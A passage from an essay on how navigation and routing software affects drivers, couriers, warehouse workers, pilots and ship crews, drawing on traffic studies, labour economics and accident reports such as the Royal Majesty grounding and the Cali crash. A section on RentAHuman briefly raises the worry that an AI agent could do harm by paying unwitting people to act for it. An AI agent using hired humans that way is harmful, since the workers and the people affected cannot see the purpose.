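These reports seem to contradict the simulations, in which traffic moved towards main roads. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) also describes apps as spreading congestion through the road network. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what routing by app is compared with. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that drivers without an app wander a little at random, so an app that finds the fastest route moves them onto the highway. Many real drivers without an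 app follow the signs and are already on the highway, so an app with live traffic data moves some of them off it when it jams. The same app could well concentrate traffic on main roads on an ordinary morning and send heavy traffic through a village on a holiday weekend.

Towns have responded to the traffic by closing streets, banning turns and lowering speed limits. These measures work by changing which roads the apps treat as legal or quick. Savino, who worked on the study, warns that the cars may reappear in the next neighbourhood. A city can avoid some of this by planning for the whole network. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) found in simulations that adjusting speed limits on the main roads that attract the most routes could spread traffic out without making travel less efficient.

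Schade and her colleagues would also like apps to tell drivers more about each route and let them choose. A lorry driver could then decide whether to accept ten more minutes in a jam to spare a residential street. This would respect drivers' choices, but the two-road example suggests it would need a lot of goodwill. The first volunteer to leave the highway loses less than a second, but the best split requires 750 people to leave, and by then each of them loses 7.5 minutes a day.

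Pujol (2026), in *Vos trajets avec Waze et Google Maps sont-ils vraiment plus longs ?*, reports that a French decree of August 2022 required navigation apps to display each trip's environmental impact and to offer a version of the trip with motorway speeds 20 km/h lower. France's highest administrative court annulled the decree a year later at the request of Coyote, a company that sells driving alerts.

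### Learning costs from drivers' choices

Google's researchers inferred route penalties from the routes people had driven, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary route planning, which starts with the penalties and finds the best route.

A common version assumes that people usually choose low-cost routes but not always. If $C(r)$ is the cost of route $r$, the chance that a driver picks it is

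$$P(r) = \frac{e^{-C(r)}}{\sum_{r'} e^{-C(r')}}$$

where the sum covers all the routes she could have taken. Suppose one route takes 24 minutes, and another takes 22 but includes an awkward turn across traffic. If drivers cared only about time, most would take the second, but 73% take the first. From the formula, the second route must then cost 1 unit more than the first ($e^{1}$ is about 2.7, and 73% is about 2.7 times 27%). If other trips have shown that a minute costs 0.5 units, the two minutes saved are worth 1 unit, so the turn must cost 2 units, or four minutes. The software can then apply that penalty to similar turns on other trips.

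This example has one unknown penalty, while Google's system had to estimate penalties across a worldwide road network. With the learned penalties, its routes exactly matched drivers' routes about a sixth more often than with the hand-tuned ones.

The method can only learn about effects that drivers consider when they choose a route. A driver who makes an awkward turn bears the stress herself, so the method can infer from her choices how much she dislikes it. She doesn't bear the 15 minutes of delay that she adds for other people on the crowded highway, so the method can't learn about that delay from any number of recorded trips. If Google recorded every commute in the two-road example, it would find 1,500 cars on the highway each morning and learn to recommend the same. People who live beside a shortcut don't appear in the data unless they are driving. Imitating drivers better therefore brings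 an app closer to user-optimal routing, adjusted for taste, but no closer to system-optimal routing. To serve the city, someone has to make the app account for effects that drivers ignore, as Google did for its 100 or so segments.

Optimising routes for goals other than time also has side effects. Henderson, Perry and colleagues (2017) examined what might happen if route planners optimised for simplicity, safety or beauty, including whether traffic would shift into certain neighbourhoods and whether routes would become more complicated.

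### What a driver can know about the objective

Drivers can see the settings they chose, such as avoiding tolls, the predicted time and any alternative routes. Some operators also publish the criterion they use to choose routes. Cornacchia and colleagues list the stated criterion for each service they tested. TomTom's options include the shortest sensible travel time and a trade-off between time and fuel, while Mapbox aims for the lowest probability of slowdowns. The entry for Google Maps is "not available". Cities aren't necessarily in a better position than drivers. Wang (2026) reports in *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic* that governments supply historical data for Google's traffic forecasts. Supplying this data doesn't give them a say in what the routes are meant to achieve.

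She can't tell whether the app gave her the quickest route by looking at the road either. Suppose the app sends her down the side road, predicts 25 minutes, and she arrives in 25 minutes. If there were 1,500 cars on the highway, the app gave her the quickest trip available. If there were 750, it made her trip 7.5 minutes longer for other people's benefit. In both cases the side road looks the same and the prediction is correct. Unlike the missing bridge, this involves a choice about whose time counts, not a mistake she could see. Sunstein takes that choice for granted when he defends satnav as a nudge, because he assumes the device shows users the best route for themselves.

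She could try a second app, but services may recommend different routes for legitimate reasons. Cornacchia and colleagues found that the routes from different services overlapped by 70% to 97% on average, and they attribute the differences to different criteria and different traffic histories. She can't tell from a conflicting recommendation which of these caused the difference.

She could also experiment on her own commute. Suppose the app's route is one minute slower than the best alternative, and travel times on each route have a day-to-day standard deviation of four minutes. She would need to drive each route on about 250 mornings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That would take more than two years of commuting, and the operator could change the software many times in that period. Google can make the same comparison much faster because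 it has data from the whole city and knows on which days it changed the costs. An outside auditor would need those costs, or at least the dates of the changes.

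## Field studies of drivers and other workers directed by software

A commuter who distrusts her navigation app can take another road and risk only being late. Software also directs taxi drivers, couriers and warehouse workers, but it affects their pay, and someone else often chooses where they go. Studies of these workers can show how much guidance helps people who are already good at the job, and how much their skill is worth once everyone has the same directions.

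### Finding passengers in Yokohama

In December 2019, a technology company let about 500 taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, use its app AI Navi free for 29 days. For drivers with no passenger, the app predicts where people will want a taxi and displays a route past those places. It takes over more of the strategic level than ordinary navigation does, because an empty taxi has no set destination and the app suggests where to go.

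Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, analysed 62,309 searches for passengers by 520 drivers, who had the app on for 5% of the searches. Drivers tended to switch it on when passengers were scarce, which biases a simple comparison against the app. Searches averaged 15.6 minutes with it on and 11.7 with it off. The researchers therefore compared searches by the same driver, and adjusted for the district and for the exact date and hour. They assumed that drivers' use of the app was otherwise close to random. This assumption is supported by the fact that, after the adjustments for place and time, the usual level of demand no longer predicted who switched the app on.

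The researchers also ran a check based on where the previous passenger got out. The passenger chooses that place, and drivers switched the app on sooner in districts where they seldom worked, so some of the app's use depended on chance. The check gave almost the same result as the main analysis, in which the app shortened searches for passengers by 5% (the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 9%). Drivers spent about 58% of their working time searching, so a 5% saving would let them carry roughly 3% more passengers an hour.

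The app's effect depended on the driver's skill. Kanazawa and colleagues ranked drivers by how quickly they had found passengers in October and November, before the trial. The app cut search time by 7.4% for the least skilled third and 6.1% for the middle third. For the most skilled third, the estimate was close to zero, with a wide margin of error. This narrowed the gap between the top and bottom thirds by 14%. The more skilled half of drivers followed 64% of the app's suggested routes and the less skilled half 62%, so the difference in benefit wasn't simply due to skilled drivers ignoring the app.

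About 61% of drivers never switched the app on, though, and nearly half of those were less skilled drivers, who stood to gain from it. The app saved a less skilled driver about a minute per search, which is hard to notice when searches vary so much in length. The result might change if every taxi in the city used the app. Drivers would then converge on the same passengers, much as commuters converge on the same highway, and part of each driver's gain would come at other drivers' expense. Passengers would still benefit from shorter waits.

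A 29-day trial is too short to test Bainbridge's warning about lost practice. If the warning applies here, novices who start with AI Navi would never learn to predict demand as well as the drivers in the top third.

### The expert part of a job

If software gives a novice some of an expert's ability, it may also change what the expert can charge. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT offer a theory of when this happens. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks that the same worker has to perform, some of which need scarce knowledge. When machines take over the simpler tasks, the rest of the job is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Pay falls when machines take over the expert tasks, because more people then qualify.

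Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their average hourly pay in the United States, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the record-keeping and price calculations, which were the expert part of their job, and kept the counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

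The formal model ranks tasks by the expertise they need, from 0 to 1. Let $e$ be a worker's expertise, $I$ the most expert task that machines can do, and $\varphi$ the most expert task in an occupation. The worker can do the job if

$$\max(e, I) \ge \varphi$$

Suppose, using invented values, that finding the way is the most expert task in taxi driving and requires an expertise of 0.5, while a would-be driver has 0.3. While machines reach only 0.4, she can't do the job, and existing drivers benefit because machines make them more productive without qualifying anyone else. Once machines reach 0.5, she and everyone else qualify, and the extra pay for knowing the streets disappears. The theory predicts that better navigation aids help expert drivers up to a point and then suddenly hurt them. Steering doesn't affect this prediction, because the model assumes that every job also includes tasks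 that any worker can do and no machine can. Robotaxis make that assumption doubtful for driving.

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, tested the theory on 303 occupations. They measured expertise by vocabulary, reasoning that descriptions of expert tasks use rarer and more specialised words. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation required was associated with an 18% rise in pay and a fall in employment. The measure gives some odd scores for single tasks, such as 11.25 for singing a cappella and 4.15 for monitoring the arrival, refuelling and departure of aircraft. Averaging over all the tasks in an occupation should remove some of these errors, but probably not all.

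### Taxi drivers since satnav and ride-hailing

Taxi driving seems to be a clear case of software taking over the part of a job that requires expertise. Thompson told MIT Sloan that deep knowledge of local streets was once "a real differentiator" for drivers. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, uses Waze and London's taxi drivers as an example of technology making valuable expertise economically irrelevant.

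American figures move in the direction the theory predicts. In lecture slides from 2026, Autor and Thompson chart employment and pay for taxi drivers and chauffeurs. There were about two and a half times as many in 2018 as in 2000. Their hourly pay grew by about 4% over the same period, compared with about 6% in other occupations. (The slides' headings put the rise in employment at 209%, which comes from subtracting two percentages that both start from 1980. They put the fall in relative pay at 5%, about twice what the chart's labels imply.)

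But phone navigation wasn't the only change in those years. Ride-hailing companies introduced automatic dispatch, which matches a passenger with a nearby driver, and they often avoided the rules that limited taxi numbers and fares. Microeconomic Insights' *The impact of new entry in regulated transport markets* treats better matching and avoiding regulation as separate advantages of the new companies in New York. Either could bring in more drivers and hold down pay even if every driver still had to memorise the streets.

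Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of disruption?*, come closer to separating these causes by comparing American cities that Uber reached at different times. After Uber arrived, the earnings of existing taxi drivers fell by about 10% relative to those in cities it hadn't yet reached. Navigation apps were available in both groups of cities, so they can't explain the difference. The 10% fall combines the effects of dispatch, pricing and new competitors. Driver numbers also grew more where rules had previously limited the number of taxis, except in New York City, which kept relatively strict licensing for ride-hailing drivers. This suggests that deregulation had a separate effect.

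Navigation apps may have made it possible for new kinds of drivers to enter the trade. NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* reports that new entrants were more likely than traditional taxi drivers to be young and female, and to combine driving with a salaried job. Few people would spend years learning a city for a few hours' work a week. Comparing cities before and after Uber arrived can't show how many of these drivers would have signed up without a phone to direct them, because nearly all of them had one.

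London, by contrast, has kept its examination for taxi drivers, the Knowledge. Candidates study 320 routes and learn 6,000 points of interest as well as the streets within six miles of Charing Cross, according to Transport for London's *TfL sees growth in applications for world-famous Knowledge of London* (2025). Software has made this expertise less necessary for getting across the city, but taxi drivers still need it to get a licence. Private hire drivers, including Uber's, don't have to pass the Knowledge.

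| Licensed drivers in London | Taxi | Private hire |
|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 25,538 | – |
| March 2020 | 22,409 | 111,590 |
| January 2025 | 16,919 | 107,884 |
| Mid-2026 | 15,938 | 111,263 |

The figures for 2020 and 2025 come from Transport for London's *Appendix 4* (2025), and the others from TaxiPoint's *Is there light at the end of the tunnel?* (2026) and *Huge rise* (2026). The number of taxi drivers has fallen by 38% since 2013/14. Satnavs were already common by then, so they alone are unlikely to explain a decline that began so late, although trainees giving up on the Knowledge would have affected the total only after some years. About two-thirds of the loss came after March 2020. TaxiPoint lists changed travel patterns, the cost of vehicles and an ageing workforce among the causes. The number of private hire drivers is nearly the same as in March 2020, so growth in their number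 doesn't explain the loss of taxi drivers since then. These figures count licences and don't measure pay.

Applications to take the examination rose from 440 in 2022 to 742 in the first 11 months of 2025, after Transport for London shortened the gaps between tests. The average time to qualify fell from 5.25 years in 2020 to three in 2025. Some people evidently still think the licence is worth three years of study, but they may want it for the right to pick up passengers who hail them in the street, which private hire drivers don't have, rather than for what they learn.

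### When delivery drivers leave the plan

Delivery drivers have a harder planning problem than taxi drivers because they have to put many stops in order. Ten stops have 3,628,800 possible orders. Finding the quickest is known as the travelling salesman problem, and computers are far better at it than people. Yet drivers often change the order the software gives them. Amazon says its drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, where they can park, when traffic is bad and which stops they can conveniently serve together, and that its route models don't fully capture any of this.

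In 2021, Amazon and MIT held a competition to build this knowledge into software. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which cover 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. Competitors had to predict the order of stops that experienced drivers had used on routes Amazon rated as high quality, rather than find the quickest order. The ratings took account of productivity, customer satisfaction and the driver's experience of the route.

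Travel time is too narrow a target because it leaves out the time drivers spend serving customers. An average training route had 148 stops and took 8.1 hours, with 3.6 hours spent travelling and 4.5 serving customers. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) examines one route from the challenge on which the driver's order took 177 minutes of travel and the quickest order took 172. On a route with 148 stops, a driver would make up those five minutes if her order saved about two seconds at each stop, for instance through easier parking. The data can't show whether drivers usually save time this way, because they include the order each driver followed but not the order Amazon had planned.

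In a student project at MIT, Li and Phillips studied 55,525 delivery routes of a soft-drink company in Mexico and the United States, and found that crews changed the planned order of stops on 75% of them. The changes increased the straight-line distance between stops by 2.6% overall, 12.1% in Mexico and 1.7% in the United States. Li and Phillips conclude that the changes "are not adding economic value", but distance alone cannot establish this, because a crew that drives slightly further to reach a shop before its lunchtime rush may well finish sooner.

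*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) used data on 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai to compare the order in which couriers visited their stops with the quickest order, computed from predicted travel times. The typical courier's order had a predicted travel time 54% longer than the computed one, and only 6% of couriers' routes were at least as quick. Couriers tended to go to whichever stop was nearest, even when that left a long trip for later. If the computed next stop was more than 37% further away than an alternative, they were more likely to choose the alternative.

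Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul found no tendency for the delivery sequences that the model rated worst to go better than it predicted. There should have been one if the couriers were avoiding traffic that the model left out. The researchers don't know what navigation tools the couriers had, so the computed sequence is an ideal, not an instruction that anyone refused. It also doesn't account for whether customers are in. They cite an estimate that 10–15% of packages need another delivery, and a courier who waits until an office opens may avoid a second trip, which the comparison doesn't count.

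Experience helped mainly by preventing orders that ran far longer than computed. New couriers' orders averaged 125% longer than the computed ones and experienced couriers' orders averaged 83% longer, but the medians were almost identical, at 55% and 54%. "Experienced" here means anyone with more than 11 days on the job, so the study can't show what a courier learns in five years.

The number of stops made a bigger difference. Couriers matched or beat the computed order on 11.5% of short routes and only 0.2% of long ones. Li and Phillips found that crews with more customers changed the plan more often and added proportionally more distance. Both results fit the prediction from Fitts and Moravec that people should overrule software on what they can see and leave the computation to it. A driver who moves one stop because a loading bay is full uses information the software lacks, but if she reorders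 forty stops by going to the nearest each time, she is attempting the computation herself.

Companies want to learn from the useful changes without copying the bad ones. Dieter, Caron and Schryen (2023), in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, note that records of past routes mix local knowledge with personal preference, and that separating the two requires asking drivers for their reasons. Until that is done, they assume that habits many drivers share reflect knowledge. The Shanghai couriers are a counterexample, since their shared habit of going to the nearest stop made their routes longer.

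Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest showing couriers only two or three good choices for the next stop and hiding the rest. They report no test of this on couriers, and it could keep couriers from making useful changes. For example, a courier who can't see that the building next door has a parcel due this afternoon can't deliver both parcels at once.

### What it costs to ignore the software

Motorists and workers may follow the same kind of directions, but they differ in who chooses the destination and what happens if they refuse.

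| Person | Who chooses the destination | Who chooses the route or order | Cost of ignoring the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorist | The motorist | The app proposes, the motorist decides | Usually a few minutes |
| Yokohama taxi driver | The passenger, or the driver between fares | The app proposes, the driver decides | Perhaps a longer search, but no penalty |
| Food courier in China | The customer and the platform | The app proposes, the courier decides | A missed deadline, and possibly fewer orders |
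| Warehouse picker with a headset | Software | Software | The next instruction doesn't come |
| Person hired by an AI agent | The agent | Often the person | No pay for an unfinished job |

*Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019) followed drivers who were free to leave an app's recommended route without justifying it. When they left it, their trips took an average of 3.1 minutes longer than the app had estimated, but times varied so much that the true average difference could be zero. Their most common reason for leaving the route was to avoid unfamiliar roads.

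Food couriers in China are also formally free to choose the order of their deliveries. In interviews for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), one said he usually met his deadlines if he followed the app's route, "which makes me feel easy". Another complained that the app "only considers distance" and did not account for obstacles on the ground. Four believed that the platform gave more orders to couriers with better delivery times, and the study's data partly supported this. A courier in that position may follow a route she knows is poor, because a late delivery could lead to fewer orders and she may not be able to prove that the route caused the delay.

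Deadlines may also make the work more dangerous. Futurism describes a study of unsafe driving by app couriers. The study's recommendations include relaxing on-time targets and replacing penalties with incentives, which imply that the hazard is the pressure to be on time rather than the directions themselves. The recommendations don't establish an injury rate or show how many crashes looser targets would prevent.

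### Warehouse headsets

A warehouse picker collects items for customers' orders. With a voice system, a headset tells her which aisle and shelf to go to. She reads out a short code from the shelf to confirm she is in the right place, then hears how many items to take. Software chooses the destination and the order of work, while she walks, lifts and watches for forklifts. The system also uses the spoken code to check on her, much as Fitts wanted machines to monitor people.

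There is less reliable evidence on how this affects pickers than on how it affects drivers. The closest group in Autor and Thompson's data is inventory clerks, whose lower pay and higher numbers fit the idea that scanners and stock systems removed the expert part of the job. But those figures cover four decades of computerisation in many kinds of workplace, so they can't isolate the effect of a headset. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite two studies suggesting that route advice can speed up picking in shops, though the layout and the work there differ from those in a warehouse.

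The evidence on autonomy is mostly anecdotal. *Beyond Job Displacement* quotes an undercover Amazon worker from 2013, who said "we are machines, we are robots". One person's account can't establish how common this feeling was or whether people left because of it. Measuring how headsets affect injuries, errors and turnover would require a company to introduce them at some sites before others and compare the sites' records.

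Warehouse workers sometimes correct the software when it lets them. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul summarise a 2022 study by Sun and colleagues of workers who received recommendations about which box to pack an order in. Workers rejected some recommendations because the algorithm lacked information and the packing was impossible, and others because the packing was possible but took more effort. A system that accepts only the planned action would prevent the second kind of rejection, but it would leave workers stuck when the plan can't work.

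The trend towards simpler jobs may reverse. Autor and Thompson note that Amazon is trying to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades. If robots take over the walking and lifting, there could be fewer jobs, but those that remain could be more technical and better paid. Workers who now pick items by following instructions from a headset wouldn't necessarily get them.

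### People hired by AI agents

In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hire people for physical work. According to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, the advertised jobs included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100. One agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. These agents decide what needs doing, so they have more control than a navigation app, whose user picks the destination.

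Far more people signed up for RentAHuman than there were jobs. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, citing WIRED, reports more than 518,000 sign-ups by mid-February and just over 11,000 jobs, or about 47 people for each job. A reporter for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing in two days. RentAHuman says on its Y Combinator page that it now runs live deployments, including a laundromat managed by AI. Advertised rates, sign-up counts and one reporter's experience don't establish what people typically earn, how often agents give them wrong instructions, or how many get hurt.

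People can turn down these jobs before they start, while a headset picker can't turn down her next shelf. But they are paid only once the job is complete (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*), so someone who has doubts halfway through loses money by stopping. They may also know very little about what the job is for. Semafor mentions a long-standing worry among AI safety activists that an agent could do harm by paying people to act for it. A courier carrying a sealed package for an agent can see that a street is dangerous and refuse to go down it, but she can't tell from the address what the delivery is for.

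## Comparison cases in aviation, shipping, medicine, education and driverless cars

A driver following a navigation app is well placed to catch its mistakes. She is already watching the road, a wrong turn usually becomes obvious within minutes and delays her by only a few more, and she is free to ignore the next instruction. Other work that people share with machines often lacks one of these conditions. Ships and airliners are the closest comparison because their crews also follow routes stored in a computer. Official investigators have reconstructed some of the failures almost minute by minute.

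### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

At noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. An autopilot steered it along a programmed route, using GPS positions to correct for wind and current. The officers on watch had to check that the equipment worked and that the ship was on its route. They had handed over more than a driver using a navigation app does, because the autopilot also steered, and their remaining work was mostly monitoring.

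*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, traces the navigation failure to a loose antenna cable. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the ship's GPS receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores sideways drift. The receiver chirped for one second in a chart room behind the main console and showed the small letters "DR" and "SOL" on its screen. The autopilot kept using the receiver's positions, which continued to change plausibly. The receiver marked them as invalid, but the autopilot's designers hadn't programmed it to read that mark because they expected a failed GPS to send blank or frozen positions.

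Wind and sea pushed the ship about 17 nautical miles off course in 33 and a half hours. That is about half a nautical mile an hour, on a ship travelling at about 14 knots. The position on the chart never jumped, so it never looked odd.

The crew had several ways to check the GPS, but two of them were circular. Officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, using coordinates from the same receiver. An alarm would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. After the cable came loose, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so they would have agreed however far the ship drifted.

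The ship also had an independent system, Loran-C, which works out position from radio stations on land and was correct when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found the two positions about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the gap at 5 p.m. was about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The depth alarm would also have warned the crew, perhaps as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero.

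As the ship neared land, there was more and more visible evidence that it was off course. The chief officer was expecting a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time and place. He couldn't see it in the glare of the sunset but took it for the buoy. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never found the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights on what turned out to be Nantucket Island, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. At 10.25 p.m. the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of the island. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, and the accident cost about $7 million.

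This began as a silent failure and became overreliance once the lookouts could see that something was wrong. The NTSB described the officers as "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display", but it also blamed their training and the design of the equipment. It suggested that after the GPS had worked well for three and a half years, the officers may have come to think a second source was unnecessary. The job also made lapses likely, since the officers stood four-hour watches. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) cites a classic finding that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

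Johnson, Shea and Holloway, in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, add that each officer assumed his colleagues were using other sources, and so felt free to rely on the GPS himself. A second person is a weak safeguard if both people rely on the same screen. They also describe a 2002 warning from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration that some mariners were passing closer to known hazards because they trusted GPS. Passing closer gives up some of the safety that better positioning provides, and it exposes ships to errors in the chart, which may be older and less accurate than the GPS. In 2006, a skipper off New Zealand who knew the local rocks well hit one that his display showed some distance to starboard.

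### A wrong beacon near Cali

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, about two hours late. Its flight computer stored the route and the autopilot flew it. The pilots chose what to enter and were responsible for checking the result. The Colombian aviation authority's *Cali Accident Report* (Aeronautica Civil, 1996) describes how this division of work failed within a few minutes.

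The controller offered the crew a different runway, which they could reach by flying straight ahead instead of passing the airport and turning back. They accepted, although it meant descending quickly and preparing a new approach. The new approach began at a radio beacon called Tulua, but the captain had just told the computer to fly directly to Cali, which had removed Tulua from the map display.

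The pilots then decided to go directly to Rozo, a beacon near the runway that their paper chart labelled "R". One of them typed R into the computer, which listed 12 beacons with that identifier, nearest first. He selected the top one, which was Romeo, more than 130 miles away near Bogotá. Rozo wasn't on the list because it could be found only by its full name. The same company had supplied the data for both the chart and the computer, but used a different naming convention for each.

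The autopilot turned the aircraft left, towards the mountains, and it flew east for about a minute, still descending. The first officer asked where they were, and the captain didn't know. They turned back towards the runway, but a mountain was in the way. According to *Boeing 757-223*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's history of the accident, the ground warning came 13 seconds before impact. The pilots applied full power and pulled up but left the speedbrakes extended. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

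This was the same kind of error that sent the skiers to Plagne instead of La Plagne, but it was much harder to recover from. It was also easier to detect than the fault on the Royal Majesty, because anyone who checked the map display would have seen the new course. The airline required a pilot to verify such a change and get the other pilot's agreement before carrying it out. Aeronautica Civil attributes the lapse mainly to the crew's self-imposed time pressure.

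Its explanation of what they did next is also relevant to other software. Pilots had learned in training that the flight computer either works or fails completely. Since the screens were on, the captain probably assumed he was using the computer incorrectly and that more typing would solve the problem. He kept searching for Tulua, which was already behind the aircraft. The official list of probable causes includes the crew's failure to return to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing.

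American Airlines had already warned its pilots about relying too much on the flight computer before the Cali crash. In 1992, a Thai Airways crew flew into a mountain near Kathmandu while trying to work out their position from the flight computer. American taught that accident in a course taken by more than 95% of its pilots, probably including the Cali crew. It had also begun advising pilots to turn to their charts when the computer made things worse. Aeronautica Civil concluded that warning crews about overreliance and telling them to switch off the automation isn't enough. People who don't realise they are lost won't know that the advice applies to them.

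The FAA credits newer warning systems, which don't depend on this realisation, with significantly reducing such crashes. They compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and check the terrain ahead along its path. This is close to Fitts's suggestion that machines should monitor people. However, such a system may get the aircraft's position from GPS or the flight computer, so it could miss a mountain if that position were as wrong as the Royal Majesty's.

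### What pilots forget

Bainbridge's argument implies that guidance weakens drivers' wayfinding but not their car handling. If so, pilots should show a similar pattern. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft well without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two of the pilots said they practised flying this way at least sometimes.

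The researchers then switched off the flight computer, so the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and charts. All had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the missed approach (the procedure for abandoning a landing) without a significant error.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
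| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Keeping above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Recognising the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

The pilots remembered how to operate the equipment. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally handles for them. When the altimeter in front of them lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters and strayed from their assigned altitude.

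Pilots said their thoughts had drifted from the flight about 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their navigation skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. But the study included 16 pilots and had not tested them earlier, so it is equally possible that the weaker navigators had always paid less attention.

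Pilots' skill at flying by hand can fade too. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had 57 pilots land by hand in a simulator, using a radio beam that guides aircraft to the runway. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains strayed beyond the licensing limits, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours, but they had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, while the first officers had averaged 16.6. The airline chose nearly all the participants at random, so the sample wasn't made up of keen volunteers.

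The captains were also about 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group, quotes a later study of 126 pilots, which found that long-haul first officers generally had more difficulty than short-haul ones. Rank therefore can't explain the whole difference, but the type of aircraft still might. In the two simulator studies, Casner's team counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck's used a tighter limit.

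### Practice as a remedy

According to RASG-PA, pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) urged airlines to permit and encourage more hand-flying in suitable conditions, at times for a whole departure or arrival. It advised against fixed quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European regulator EASA, is more cautious about practice on passenger flights and advises airlines to assess the conditions for it carefully. Its advice isn't binding, and some European airlines still require full automation for everything except take-off and landing.

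Both regulators face the same trade-off, because practising hand-flying on a real flight slightly raises the risk today but reduces it in a future emergency. Airlines can monitor that extra risk in their flight data. But RASG-PA notes that pilots may avoid hand-flying for fear of being punished for deviations recorded in these data, so it wants airlines to tolerate more variation from pilots who are practising.

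Hand-flying also mainly exercises the skills that Casner's pilots had kept. A pilot who steers by hand along a route on a map display doesn't practise working out where she is. Casner and colleagues therefore suggest separate practice in navigation and in diagnosing faults, possibly on desktop simulators. For a driver, navigation practice would mean driving without directions, whereas hand-flying is more like driving without cruise control.

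In Lambiotte's model, people can give up a tool more easily if they relearn the skill quickly. RASG-PA quotes a 2011 thesis reporting that flight skill returned to as much as 75% of proficiency after five minutes of practice. This is encouraging for a training programme but not for an emergency, since the Cali crew had 13 seconds after the ground warning.

The US Navy tried a different remedy by bringing back navigation by the stars. The Naval Academy stopped teaching it in 2006 and began again in 2015, partly because of fears that an attacker could disrupt GPS. A sextant typically gives a position to within a mile or two, compared with 100 metres for the Royal Majesty's receiver. But a backup only has to be accurate enough to expose a serious error, and a sextant would easily have exposed the ship's 17-mile one. It also doesn't depend on satellites, cables or software, unlike the hourly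 positions on the ship's chart. A few hours of teaching won't keep officers proficient for a whole career, though, so the remedy's value depends on how often they practise at sea.

### When the machine does the looking

Navigation apps leave the driver to watch the road, but AI in colonoscopy helps the doctor look. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find growths called polyps, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the video as she goes. She still controls the instrument and decides what to remove. The skill at risk is therefore noticing, which Fitts assigned to people, and the doctor needs that skill to catch any polyps the AI misses.

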